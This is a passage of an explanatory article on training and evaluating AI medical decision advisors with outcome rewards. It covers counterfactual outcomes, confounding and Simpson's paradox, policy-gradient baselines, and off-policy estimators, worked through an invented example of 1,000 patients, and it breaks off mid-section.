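# Training AI decision advisors on outcomes when the alternative is never observed

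## Why only one outcome is ever seen

An AI decision advisor recommends options to whoever makes a decision, such as a treatment to a doctor or a policy to a ministry. Engineers can train one to imitate what experts did, or to give answers that its users like. Neither signal measures what matters most to the people the decision affects. Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, shows this with statins, the drugs that lower cholesterol. A model that copies doctors who prescribe by cholesterol level alone takes no account of heart attacks, and a model trained to please users who favour diet and exercise will tend to recommend them whether or not they work better. The natural proposal is therefore an outcome reward, a training signal computed from what happened after the decision, for example by giving the advisor a point if the patient lives.

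Suppose a patient has a serious infection and there are two treatments, A and B. The advisor recommends A, the doctor gives A, and a month later the patient is alive. The advice saved the patient's life if they would have died on B, but made no difference to survival if they would have lived on B too. The outcome doesn't show which is true, because the patient never received B. If the patient had died, we still wouldn't know whether B would have worked or whether nothing would have. *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2024) illustrates this with two heart-transplant patients. Zeus dies within five days of getting his new heart and would have lived without it. Hera gets a heart, lives, and would have lived anyway. The reader knows what would have happened to them without the transplant only because the textbook stipulates it, as if "by divine revelation".

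Let X be what the record contains about a case (age, blood pressure, test results) and U what it leaves out, such as how ill the patient looked to the doctor at the bedside. R is the recommendation, D is the option taken, and Y is the outcome, here 1 for survival and 0 for death. For each option d, the potential outcome Y(d) is the result the case would have under d. Our patient has two potential outcomes, Y(A) and Y(B). The observed outcome is the one for the option taken, Y = Y(D), a link that epidemiologists call consistency. The other is the counterfactual outcome, which is never observed. R and D need separate letters because doctors can overrule the advisor. When R is A and D is B, the record contains Y(B) but not Y(A), the outcome under the option the advisor recommended.

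Writing a patient's outcome under treatment A as Y(A) assumes that the outcome has a single value. That requires A to be one well-defined treatment, since a transplant by a skilled surgeon may end differently from one by a clumsy surgeon. It also requires that the outcome not depend on which treatments other patients get. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, give competition for resources as a case where this second condition fails, as it would if an advisor sent everyone to the same few intensive-care beds.

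In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, Holland (1986) named this difficulty the fundamental problem of causal inference: nobody can observe both potential outcomes of the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect, Y(A) − Y(B), on that unit. He emphasized "observe" because assumptions can sometimes let us infer the effect. Someone who flicks a light switch feels sure of both outcomes, having seen one right after the other. This confidence assumes that the lamp responds the same way at any moment and that the first flick doesn't affect the result of the second. Those assumptions are reasonable for a lamp, but a week of A changes a patient, and a fourth-grader who has spent a year on one arithmetic course can't return to the same starting point to try the other.

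### Answers that a checker can grade

Language models have improved a great deal through training on results, and it would be easy to expect the same of advisors. But the best-known successes come from tasks without a hidden alternative. A maths answer, in the words of *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning, "either matches the known result or it doesn't". The checker can grade any answer, including answers that the model never gave. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, the main difficulty then becomes finding rare correct answers in a huge space of possible ones, and the method applies only where somebody can verify the output objectively. (This literature has its own use of "outcome-based". As *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) explains, the word there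 means that the reward falls on the final answer and not on the steps. An advisor's outcome reward comes from an event in the world.)

Forecasting ordinary events looks closer to giving advice, since forecasts are scored against what happens in the world. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 questions about events whose outcomes had since become known. The model produced four separate probabilities for each question. The training program scored all four against the one outcome that occurred and pushed the model towards those that scored better than the average of the four. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the model's Brier score, the mean squared error of its probabilities, fell from 0.247 to 0.179. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) similarly trained a model on resolved questions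 from the prediction market Polymarket, and let it search for its own evidence.

If the advisor gives four recommendations instead of the four probabilities, two for A and two for B, and the doctor gives A, the record supplies a reward only for the two that recommended A. The comparison the advisor would learn from can't be made. A single election result can grade every forecast of it because the forecasts don't change who wins, but a patient's survival may depend on which treatment is chosen. Forecasts about a particular option have the same problem, because "this patient will survive on B" can't be checked for a patient who gets A.

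### From one patient to an average

Holland's "statistical solution" is to estimate the average effect over a whole population instead of the effect on a single patient. This average effect, E[Y(A) − Y(B)], where E stands for the population average, equals E[Y(A)] − E[Y(B)]. Patients who got A provide information about the first term, and patients who got B provide information about the second.

However, an average effect can hide opposite effects on individuals. Hernán and Robins list both potential outcomes for 20 members of Zeus's family. Ten would die with a transplant and ten would die without one, so the average effect is zero. Yet the transplant would kill six people who would otherwise live and save six who would otherwise die. Even a perfect randomised trial would not reveal this, because it shows how many people die under each option but not whether the same people would die under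 both. Holland warned that for someone who cares about one particular unit, the average may be "irrelevant, no matter how carefully we estimate it". This limits what anyone can claim about advice to an individual patient, but it matters less for judging an advisor that will advise thousands.

For that purpose the average to look at is the policy value. A policy π is a rule that assigns an option π(x) to every case with record x, and its value is the average outcome if the rule decided every case:

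V(π) = E[Y(π(X))]

Weisenthal defines the treatment problem as the search for the policy with the highest expected utility for patients. He stresses that this expectation is about intervention, meaning what would happen if the policy set the treatment. That differs from what happened to people who got the treatment in the past, and a treatment can look beneficial by one measure and harmful by the other.

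### A thousand patients

In an invented example, a hospital has records of 1,000 patients, 500 with a mild form of a disease and 500 with a severe form. Doctors gave treatment A to 20% of the mild cases and 80% of the severe ones, and treatment B to everyone else.

| Group | Treatment | Patients | Survivors | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | A | 100 | 95 | 0.95 |
| Mild | B | 400 | 360 | 0.90 |
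| Severe | A | 400 | 240 | 0.60 |
| Severe | B | 100 | 50 | 0.50 |
| All | A | 500 | 335 | 0.67 |
| All | B | 500 | 410 | 0.82 |

A is the better treatment for both mild and severe patients. If all 1,000 patients got A, survival would be 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.775, compared with 0.70 if all got B. But anyone who compared the recorded outcomes by treatment alone would find survival of 0.67 with A and 0.82 with B, and would conclude that B is better by 15 percentage points. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

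Four in five of the patients on A were severe cases, and four in five of those on B were mild. If the 500 patients on A had received B instead, 290 of them would have survived (90 of the mild and 200 of the severe), a rate of 0.58. Their survival rate on A was 0.67, so A improved it by 0.09. But they were sicker to begin with. The other 500 patients survived on B at a rate of 0.82, which is 0.24 higher than the 0.58 that the patients on A would have reached on the same treatment. Subtracting this 0.24 from the gain of 0.09 gives the misleading raw difference of −0.15. Holland called the raw difference the prima facie effect, and noted that the average of Y(A) among those who received A need not equal its average over everybody.

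The same record shows how much of a policy's value is never observed. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) splits the value into cases where the proposed policy matches the recorded decision and cases where it differs. For the policy "A for everyone", the two match for the 500 patients who got A, of whom 335 survived. The other 500 got B, so their survival on A has to be estimated. The rates in the table give an estimate of 380 survivors among the mild cases and 60 among the severe ones, or 440 in all. Adding the 335 observed survivors gives the 775, so more than half of the total is estimated.

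The rates also don't show who benefits. Of the 500 severe patients, 300 would survive on A and 250 on B. These totals would be the same whether A saved 50 people who would die on B and harmed none, or saved 250 such people and lost 200 who would have lived on B.

### When one patient can stand in for another

Filling in those 440 survivors from the table means assuming that the 100 mild patients who got A show how the 400 who did not would have fared on it, and likewise for the severe patients. Rosenbaum and Rubin, who describe causal effects as in a sense a missing-data problem, set out two conditions under which this is legitimate and called them together strong ignorability.

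Ignorability proper, which many authors call unconfoundedness or the absence of unmeasured confounders, is the condition

(Y(A), Y(B)) ⊥ D | X

where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". In words: among patients with the same record, those who got A and those who got B would on average have fared alike under either treatment. The example simply stipulates this, with severity as the only thing in X. Had the doctors also acted on signs of severity that nobody wrote down, the comparison within each group would mislead too.

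Overlap is the condition

0 < P(D = A | X = x) < 1 for every x

so that each kind of patient sometimes got A and sometimes B. Here the probabilities are 0.2 for the mild and 0.8 for the severe. To evaluate one particular policy, less will do: the logged cases must include, for each kind of patient, some who got the option that this policy would choose.

With both in place the missing average becomes an observed one, in two steps:

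E[Y(d) | X = x] = E[Y(d) | D = d, X = x] = E[Y | D = d, X = x]

Ignorability licenses the first step, consistency the second, and overlap ensures that there are patients to average over on the right-hand side. Averaging the result over the mix of patients in the whole population gives the policy value, which is how 0.95 and 0.60 became 0.775. (Reweighting the logged cases corrects the raw comparison as well.)

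A randomised trial meets both conditions by design, because the experimenter chose the probability of each treatment using only recorded information. Old records may not meet them. *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* (2025) describes unconfoundedness and overlap as the earliest and most widely used assumptions of their kind, but easy to violate. *Learning Optimal Policies from Observational Data* (2018) treats the two together as sufficient to identify the best policy from the data.

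Ignorability is the more troublesome of the two assumptions, because no amount of data from the same records can confirm it. Weisenthal imagines an analysis of statins that leaves out socioeconomic status. The estimate would be wrong, and nothing in the data would reveal the error. This problem is especially relevant to advisors, which have only the records, while the people who made the old decisions could know things from seeing the case in person. *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (2024) therefore models the existing policy, such as a physician's, as a function of both the recorded variables X and the unrecorded variables U, and the proposed algorithm as a function of X alone.

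Overlap often fails, though the failures are at least partly visible. Doctors who follow a guideline treat similar patients alike, which leaves few exceptions to learn from. A longer patient record makes ignorability more believable, but it also makes overlap harder to achieve because fewer patients share the same record. Rosenbaum and Rubin observed that unless X takes only a few values, nearly every value will occur with one treatment only, so the analyst needs a statistical model to determine which patients count as similar.

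Recent systems still have these problems. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) describes an advisor for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A language model trained on clinicians' past behaviour proposes treatments, and a separate numerical model, which contains the information about outcomes, selects among them. The reported values are, in the paper's words, "not identified treatment effects or changes in mortality".

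### Reward and regret

The reward for a recommendation is the outcome that followed. Its regret is the highest expected outcome that any option offers for that kind of case, minus the expected outcome of the option chosen. A mistaken recommendation can have a much higher average reward than the best possible recommendation in a different case. For example, a mild patient on B survives with probability 0.90 but would have survived with probability 0.95 on A, so recommending B has a regret of 0.05. A severe patient on A survives with probability only 0.60, but no option is better, so recommending A has zero regret.

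Regret cannot be read off the results, even for patients who lived. In hindsight their shortfall is zero, since no outcome beats survival. But a mild patient who survives on B still faced a 10% risk of death when a 5% risk was available, and an advisor that keeps recommending B to such patients will lose one more in every 20. For a patient who died, the shortfall in hindsight is either 0 or 1, depending on what would have happened under a different treatment, which the record does not contain.

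Regret also applies to whole policies. Under the doctors' actual practice, 745 of the 1,000 patients survived. "A for everyone" would have saved 775, so the practice's regret was 0.03 per patient, or 30 lives. The 745 can be counted from the record, but the 775 depends on the estimate of 440 survivors.

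## What rewarding outcomes teaches an advisor

An advisor can learn which treatment is better from outcomes alone, even though it sees the result of only one treatment for each patient. Suppose it chooses its recommendations at random, with probabilities that training can adjust, and the doctor always follows them. Some patients get A, similar patients get B, and the two groups differ only by chance. If the reward is the outcome Y, then over many patients A earns more reward than B wherever A saves more lives, and training makes the advisor more likely to recommend A there. This is called a contextual bandit problem. *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (2026) describes it as one in which a policy sees a context, takes one action and receives an immediate reward, and each context is independent of the others.

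### The policy gradient

Let π(d|x) be the probability that the advisor recommends option d to a patient with record x. Let θ stand for the model's adjustable parameters, and let m(x, d) = E[Y(d) | X = x] be the average outcome of such patients under d. The policy value is then

V = E[ Σ π(d|X) m(X, d) ]

where the sum runs over the options d. To improve the advisor, the training program needs the gradient ∇V, the direction in which a small change to θ raises V fastest. Changing the model's parameters doesn't change how patients respond to a drug, so only π varies with θ:

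∇V = E[ Σ ∇π(d|X) m(X, d) ]

This sum contains the outcome under every option, and a patient supplies only one. But the chain rule gives ∇log π = ∇π / π, so ∇π equals π ∇log π, and

∇V = E[ Σ π(d|X) m(X, d) ∇log π(d|X) ]

Each option's term now carries the probability with which the advisor recommends it. That makes the sum an average over the advisor's own random draws, and a single draw is a fair sample of it. Since D is that draw and Y is the outcome that followed,

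∇V = E[ Y ∇log π(D|X) ]

The hospital knows every quantity on the right side of the formula once it has observed the outcome. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* derives the same formula for language models and traces it to an algorithm called REINFORCE. Most training of language models by reward is based on this formula.

The last step needs ignorability, which holds here, as in a randomised trial, because the advisor drew D using only X and a random number. The estimate from one patient is therefore unbiased. It may point the wrong way, but the average over patients is the true gradient.

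This step fails if clinicians chose the treatments. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* takes its rewards, +100 for survival and −100 for death, from old records of clinicians' decisions, so it depends on methods for learning from logged data. If doctors only occasionally overrule the advisor, replacing D with R makes the gradient unbiased again, provided that doctors keep responding to its recommendations in the same way. But this is the gradient of a different quantity, the average outcome of giving this advice to these doctors.

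### What the baseline removes

In practice the training program subtracts a baseline b(X) from the outcome, usually an estimate of how patients with that record fare on average:

∇V = E[ (Y − b(X)) ∇log π(D|X) ]

Subtracting the baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged. For a given record, the baseline contributes b(x) Σ π(d|x) ∇log π(d|x), which equals b(x) Σ ∇π(d|x). The probabilities add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0. This works only if b depends on the record and not on the option taken.

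The severe patients in the hospital example, who survive with probability 0.60 on A and 0.50 on B, illustrate the effect of the baseline. Suppose the advisor recommends each treatment half the time, and its only parameter, θ, is the log-odds of recommending A. Then ∇log π is +0.5 when the patient gets A and −0.5 when the patient gets B. Increasing θ makes the advisor more likely to recommend A in future.

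| Treatment and result | Share of cases | Push, no baseline | Push, b = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, survives | 0.30 | +0.500 | +0.225 |
| A, dies | 0.20 | 0 | −0.275 |
| B, survives | 0.25 | −0.500 | −0.225 |
| B, dies | 0.25 | 0 | +0.275 |
| Average | | +0.025 | +0.025 |

Both columns average 0.025, the exact gradient. Without a baseline, however, the advisor learns nothing from deaths, and each survival shifts it strongly towards the treatment that patient received. The baseline cuts the variance of the gradient estimate from 0.137 to 0.061. For the mild patients, who nearly all survive, a baseline of 0.925 cuts it from 0.231 to 0.017. So b(X) adjusts for the part of a case's difficulty that is visible in the record, but not for the part that depends on U, or for luck.

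Such learning also provably finds the best option, at least in the simplest setting. *Small steps no more* (2025) covers a fixed list of options, with rewards in a fixed range and no two options exactly equal in value. It proves that an algorithm that sees only the reward of the option it tried converges on the best one with probability one, whatever constant learning rate the programmer picks. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) had already shown that with a constant learning rate the error can shrink in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of trials. The algorithm doesn't need to be told to explore, because its updates get smaller as it nears certainty and so it never stops trying alternatives.

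With two options, the expected step is the learning rate times the gap in value times π(1 − π), where π is the probability of choosing the better option. π(1 − π) is 0.25 for an undecided advisor and about 0.01 for one that recommends the better option 1% of the time. An advisor that first learned to copy a practice of almost always choosing the worse option will therefore start to correct itself about 25 times more slowly than an undecided one. Speeding up the updates is risky because, as *Small steps no more* explains, some faster variants can settle on a worse option early and then sample it forever.

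### How many patients it takes

A guarantee about the limit doesn't establish how many patients it takes to get near it. In the table, a typical push with the baseline is about 0.25 in size, ten times the average push the advisor is supposed to learn from. The choice between A and B accounts for only about 1% of the variance in survival among these patients (0.0025 out of 0.2475). The rest comes from unrecorded differences between patients and from chance.

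A standard calculation from trial design gives a sense of the numbers. Suppose 80% of patients survive on A and 75% on B, and an investigator wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of patients needed on each treatment is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) / (0.80 − 0.75)²

n = 7.84 × 0.3475 / 0.0025 ≈ 1,090

Here 1.96 comes from the 5% test and 0.84 from the 80% power, and the second bracket adds the variances of the two outcomes. The total across both treatments is about 2,180 patients. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, distinguishing 80% from 79% takes about 25,550 patients per treatment. These numbers are for one comparison, and an advisor that tailors its recommendations needs a comparison for every kind of patient who might respond differently, unless some kinds can be assumed to respond alike.

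An advisor can adjust its probabilities before a result is statistically significant, so it can learn something from samples smaller than 1,090. But with only 100 patients on each treatment, the worse treatment will have the better survival record about one time in five.

The method already works in a commercial product where feedback is plentiful. The code editor Cursor has a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. The company trains it on which suggestions users accept or reject, and releases new versions throughout the day. Cursor reports that the resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions and has a 28% higher acceptance rate. At that volume, 2,180 requests arrive in about half a second, while a hospital with 1,000 suitable patients a year would need more than two years to treat that many and would then have to wait for the outcomes. Cursor's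 reward is also easier to collect because it records only whether the programmer accepted a suggestion, not whether the suggestion later turned out to contain a bug.

### Several answers, one patient

Engineers who train language models on maths or code have a cheaper way to remove the difficulty of a case. As *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* describes, they can sample many candidate solutions and reinforce those that score higher. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used version, the model writes several answers to the same prompt and the program scores each one. The average score of the group serves as the baseline:

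advantage of answer i = (score of i − group mean) / group standard deviation

All the answers are to the same problem, so a hard problem lowers every score and the subtraction removes that effect. *Back to Basics* (2024) applied a closely related method to language models, comparing each answer's score with the average score of the other answers.

Both methods need more than one scored answer. In a group of one, the mean equals the only score, so the advantage is zero whatever the outcome. Larger groups can have the same problem. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) points out that when the answers to a prompt are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the computation is wasted.

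If an advisor writes eight recommendations for one patient, only those that match the treatment given have an outcome to score. They all share that outcome, so their advantages are zero. Counting the other recommendations as failures would be worse than leaving them out, because training would then push the advisor towards treatment A whenever a patient survived on it, even if the patient would also have survived on treatment B.

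*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (Xu and Ding, 2025) replaces the group mean with a running estimate of the expected reward, so a single answer is enough for an update. In experiments with an eight-billion-parameter model, this gave higher accuracy than GRPO. For an advisor, the estimate is b(X), and it has to come from other patients with similar records. Training then compares different people again, so it needs the sample sizes calculated above.

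### Restarting a software agent

Unlike a patient, a software agent can return to the moment of decision and take the other option. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) use this in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* to train agents that answer questions by searching and reading documents. A correct final answer doesn't show which of a dozen searches helped, so at a saved decision point their program restores the state of the agent's tools, runs the action the agent chose, restores the state again and runs an alternative. The same fixed version of the agent finishes both branches, and the difference between the final scores estimates the decision's value.

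This is close to observing Y(A) − Y(B) for a single case, though with some noise, because the agent may act differently each time it continues. It depends on an exact copy of the starting point, including facts that the agent itself can't see, such as internal counters in the tools. In a hospital, those hidden facts would be U and the patient's whole bodily state. (A simulated patient can be restarted, but the outcomes then come from the simulator.)

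Replaying every decision would double the work, so Meng and colleagues replay a random subset. A predictor first assigns each decision an estimated credit, c. If the program replays that decision with probability q and observes a difference Δ, the credit becomes

c + (Δ − c) / q

and otherwise it stays at c. Suppose c is 0.1, q is 0.2 and the replay gives a difference of 1. The corrected credit is 4.6, far more than any decision could be worth, but it makes up for the four decisions in five that the program doesn't check. On average the predictor's errors cancel, at the price of occasional very large corrections.

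The alternative also must not depend on the action the agent chose, for the same reason that b(X) can't depend on D. If the program picked an especially weak alternative whenever the agent chose badly, the bad choice would receive positive credit and training would reinforce it.

The agents answered questions from two collections, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, that require facts from several passages. They succeeded only if they gave the right answer and cited all the supporting evidence. Their success rate was 56.71% on HotpotQA and 36.82% on MuSiQue, 4.19 and 3.86 percentage points higher than a method that did the same amount of replay but didn't apply the correction. The gains are moderate, and the effect of any single update remained uncertain. But every comparison used two runs that started in the same state, and patient data can't provide such pairs, however many patients it covers.

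### Rewarding agreement with experts

Outcomes are slow and noisy, and each patient has only one, so developers of medical advisors often reward something else. *Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026) describes a language model for liver cancer that is rewarded for recommendations consistent with guidelines and for predicting how long the patient lived. The second reward depends on the outcome, but it scores only the forecast, so a model that correctly predicts an early death receives the full reward whether or not another treatment would have prevented the death.

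*Reinforcement Learning in Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues, 2026) trains a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by rewarding it for agreeing with the patient's own oncologist. The data are the records of 950 patients at the University of California, San Francisco: 665 for training, 143 for choosing among versions of the model and 142 for the final test. The model starts with a one-line summary of the patient, can look up facts in the record over at most five turns, and must then recommend a first treatment.

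A larger model, GPT-5.2, scores the attempt by comparing it with the treatment and reasoning that the oncologist documented. It gives up to five points each for gathering information, choosing the treatment and reasoning. The reward is the total divided by 15, minus 0.2 for badly formatted requests and 0.4 for failing to recommend anything in time. Because the oncologist's decision is fixed, GPT-5.2 can score any number of attempts at the same case. The program generated eight per patient, which made group comparisons possible.

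Training raised the small model's average reward on the test patients from 0.3388 to 0.6085, a gain of 79.60%. The trained model scored 18.82% higher than GPT-5.2, which averaged 0.5121. About two-thirds of that lead (0.063 out of 0.096) comes from the penalty for running out of turns, because GPT-5.2 made no recommendation in 17% of its attempts and the trained model in about 1%. The trained model matched the documented treatment more closely, with 3.45 points out of five against 2.70, but GPT-5.2 scored slightly higher on information and reasoning. The trained model had also practised on 665 patients with this judge, and GPT-5.2 had not. GPT-5.2 had extracted the oncologists' decisions from their notes, so if it misread a note, the error became part of the answer used for scoring. Each result comes from a single training run.

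Chen and colleagues say that the model's actions do not "generate counterfactual treatment outcomes", and that the documented treatment may be one of several defensible ones. Their comparison with doctors supports the second point. Four oncologists worked through 34 of the test cases under the same rules and averaged 0.573, with only 2.9 points out of five for the choice of treatment. The trained model scored 0.600 on those cases. The score doesn't show whether the model learned to choose better than these oncologists or learned the habits of the hospital whose records it trained on.

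The hospital example shows how much agreement and benefit can differ. Its doctors gave A to 20% of mild patients and 80% of severe ones.

| Policy | Agreement with doctors | Survivors per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| B for mild, A for severe | 80% | 750 |
| A for everyone | 50% | 775 |
| B for everyone | 50% | 700 |
| A for mild, B for severe | 20% | 725 |

An agreement reward is highest for the policy in the top row, which copies the doctors' usual choice in each group and saves 25 fewer patients than "A for everyone". The reward is also the same for the best policy and the worst, although the best saves 75 more patients.

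High agreement does limit how much an advisor can change outcomes. If it departs from the doctors in 2% of cases, following it can't raise or lower survival by more than two percentage points. Agreement is also better evidence of benefit where the experts had good evidence themselves. If oncologists choose treatments that trials support, an advisor that matches the oncologists will recommend those treatments too. Rewarding agreement also discourages gross errors, such as proposing a drug that the patient can't tolerate.

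The reward doesn't depend on how the 950 colon-cancer patients fared, so a treatment that failed counts as a correct answer just as much as one that worked. Adding outcomes to the reward would help only where the model recommends the treatment the patient received, because the results of other treatments were never observed. But the model can do better than the oncologists only in cases where it recommends a different treatment.

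## Estimating the value of new advice from old decisions

A hospital can use off-policy evaluation to estimate how patients would fare under new advice before anyone follows it, because its logged data include similar patients for whom doctors made the other choice. The target policy π is the advisor's rule, and the behaviour policy μ is the doctors' rule, so μ(d|x) is the probability that doctors gave option d to a patient with record x. *Offline Contextual Multi-armed Bandits for Mobile Health Interventions* (2020) lists three estimators as the core of the field: the direct method, inverse propensity weighting and the doubly robust estimator. All three need ignorability, because any of them can be wrong if doctors acted on an unrecorded factor U.

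### Predicting the missing outcomes

For the direct method, an analyst first fits an outcome model m̂(x, d), which predicts the average outcome of patients with record x under option d. The analyst then applies the model to every logged patient, using the options that the target policy would choose, and averages the predictions:

V̂(direct) = (1/n) Σᵢ Σ_d π(d|xᵢ) m̂(xᵢ, d)

Here i runs over the n logged patients. The earlier figure of 0.775 for "A for everyone" was a direct estimate that used the survival rates for each group and treatment as its model.

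The accuracy of the estimate depends on the model. A model that ignored severity would predict 0.67 for everyone on A and 0.82 for everyone on B, which repeats the misleading raw comparison. Errors in real models tend to be harder to see. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) points out that analysts usually fit the model without regard to the target policy. The model may then be accurate for the choices doctors often made but poor for the choices the advisor would make. If doctors never gave A to mild patients, the model would still predict those patients' outcomes on A by extrapolating from severe patients.

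### Weighting the recorded outcomes

Inverse propensity weighting uses no outcome model. It keeps the recorded outcomes and corrects the proportions in which the options occur. Each patient gets an importance weight, the target policy's probability of the option the patient received divided by the behaviour policy's:

wᵢ = π(dᵢ|xᵢ) / μ(dᵢ|xᵢ)

V̂(weighted) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ yᵢ

For "A for everyone", patients who got B have weight zero. A mild patient on A has weight 1/0.2 = 5 and stands for five mild patients, and a severe patient on A has weight 1/0.8 = 1.25. The table has 95 survivors among the mild patients on A and 240 among the severe ones, so the estimate is

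(95/0.2 + 240/0.8) / 1000 = (475 + 300) / 1000 = 0.775

For "B for everyone" it is (360/0.8 + 50/0.2) / 1000 = 0.70. Weighting therefore reverses the raw comparison, in which B looked better.

The estimate is unbiased whatever the outcomes look like. The proof takes three steps:

E[w Y] = E[ Σ_d μ(d|X) × (π(d|X)/μ(d|X)) × E[Y | D = d, X] ]

= E[ Σ_d π(d|X) E[Y | D = d, X] ]

= E[ Σ_d π(d|X) m(X, d) ] = V(π)

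The first line averages over the doctors' choices. The second cancels μ, which requires overlap, meaning that μ(d|x) must be above zero wherever π(d|x) is. The third uses consistency and ignorability to replace the average outcome of patients with a given X who got d with m(X, d), the average outcome that all patients with that X would have under d.

Without overlap, part of the sum is missing. If no mild patient had ever received A, the 500 mild patients would add nothing to it, and the estimate for "A for everyone" would be 300/1000 = 0.30.

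### Combining the two

The doubly robust estimator starts from the direct method's prediction and uses the weights to correct it with the errors that the model made on recorded cases:

V̂(doubly robust) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ Σ_d π(d|xᵢ) m̂(xᵢ, d) + wᵢ (yᵢ − m̂(xᵢ, dᵢ)) ]

Statisticians had long used doubly robust estimation for incomplete data, and *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) applied it to policies. The estimate is unbiased if either the outcome model or the treatment probabilities are correct.

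To see why, suppose the analyst uses estimated probabilities μ̂ in the weights. Let Δ = m̂ − m be the error of the outcome model and ρ = μ/μ̂ the ratio of true to estimated probability. For a patient with record x, the bracket averages

Σ_d π(d|x) [ m̂ + ρ (m − m̂) ] = Σ_d π(d|x) [ m + (1 − ρ) Δ ]

The bias is therefore the average of (1 − ρ)Δ under the target policy. A perfect outcome model makes Δ zero and perfect probabilities make 1 − ρ zero, so either one removes the bias. If both are slightly wrong, the bias is small because their errors multiply. For example, probabilities that are wrong by 10% and predictions that are wrong by 0.05 give a bias of at most 0.005.

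The hospital example shows all four combinations for "A for everyone". The wrong outcome model predicts 0.67 for every patient on A, and the wrong probabilities give every patient an even chance of receiving A.

| Outcome model | Probabilities | Direct | Weighted | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.67 | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.775 | 0.67 | 0.775 |
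| Wrong | Wrong | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

In the second row, the 100 mild patients on A have 28 more survivors than the model predicts, and the 400 severe patients have 28 fewer. Weighting these differences gives 28 × 5 − 28 × 1.25 = 105 additional survivors per 1,000, which raises the estimate from 0.67 to 0.775. In the last row, both models leave out severity, so the two differences get the same weight and cancel. This failure is realistic because an analyst who leaves a variable out of one model will probably leave it out of the other.

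Combining two wrong models can also produce a larger error than using one alone. If the true probability of an option is 0.05 and the analyst estimates it as 0.01, then ρ is 5, and the correction turns an error of Δ into one of −4Δ.

Dudík and colleagues tested the estimators on nine public classification datasets, in which the correct label of every item is known. They drew a label at random for each item and recorded only whether it was right, so each record had one visible outcome. They could then compare each estimate of a classifier's error rate with the true rate. Over 500 repetitions, the direct method had by far the largest bias, because its linear model fitted poorly. The other two estimators were unbiased, and the doubly robust estimates varied less. The experimenters knew the exact probabilities of their random draws, but a hospital studying its doctors' decisions does not know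 how likely each decision was. The test therefore gives more support to the claim that doubly robust estimates are precise than to the claim that they remain accurate when a model is wrong.

### A few patients with large weights

Weighting is unbiased, but a single estimate may be far off. Suppose that by chance 110 mild patients receive A instead of 100. The weights count them as 550 people, and the estimate for "A for everyone" rises by almost five percentage points, although the treatment has not changed.

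A common repair, called self-normalisation, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

V̂(self-normalised) = Σᵢ wᵢ yᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

With 110 mild patients on A, the self-normalised estimate is about 0.783, close to the true 0.775. Unlike plain weighting, this method can't produce a survival rate above 1, but it has a small bias that disappears as the data grow. Over repeated samples of 1,000 patients, with treatments drawn at the known probabilities, the standard error is about 0.046 for plain weighting, 0.019 for the self-normalised version and 0.017 for the doubly robust estimator with a correct outcome model. Since A and B differ by 0.075, plain weighting would often rank them wrongly.

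The effective sample size shows how much information the weights leave:

ESS = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

If every outcome has the same variance σ², the variance of the self-normalised estimate is σ²/ESS, just as the variance of an ordinary average is σ²/n. For "A for everyone", 100 patients have weight 5 and 400 have weight 1.25, so the ESS is 1000² / 3125 = 320. If doctors had given A to only 2% of the mild patients, ten people with weight 50 would represent all 500, and the ESS would fall to 39. The count is only a guide, because it ignores the outcomes, but an analyst can compute it before looking at any of them. (With several decisions in a row the weights multiply, and the ESS falls much faster.)

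Analysts also clip the weights, replacing any weight above a cap with the cap, which is equivalent to setting a floor under the probabilities. Clipping lowers variance but adds bias, which can change which policy scores higher. With a cap of 2.5, "A for everyone" scores (95 × 2.5 + 240 × 1.25)/1000 = 0.54 and "B for everyone" scores 0.575, so the worse policy scores higher. It still does after self-normalising the clipped weights, which gives scores of 0.72 and 0.77. The cap reduces the large weights that correct for the doctors' habits, which here belong to mild patients on A and severe patients on B.

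Clipping does less damage inside the doubly robust estimator because it shrinks only the correction. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, describe a related method that switches to the direct estimate where the weights are large, but they recommend trimming, which drops cases whose probabilities are too close to 0 or 1. Trimming gives an accurate estimate, but only for the patients who remain.

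### Training on an estimate

So far, the target policy has been fixed before anyone looked at the data. Training changes an advisor's policy to raise the estimated value, which makes the same estimator much less reliable.

The training step itself is a small change to the policy gradient. The doctors, not the advisor, drew the logged options, so each case needs its importance weight:

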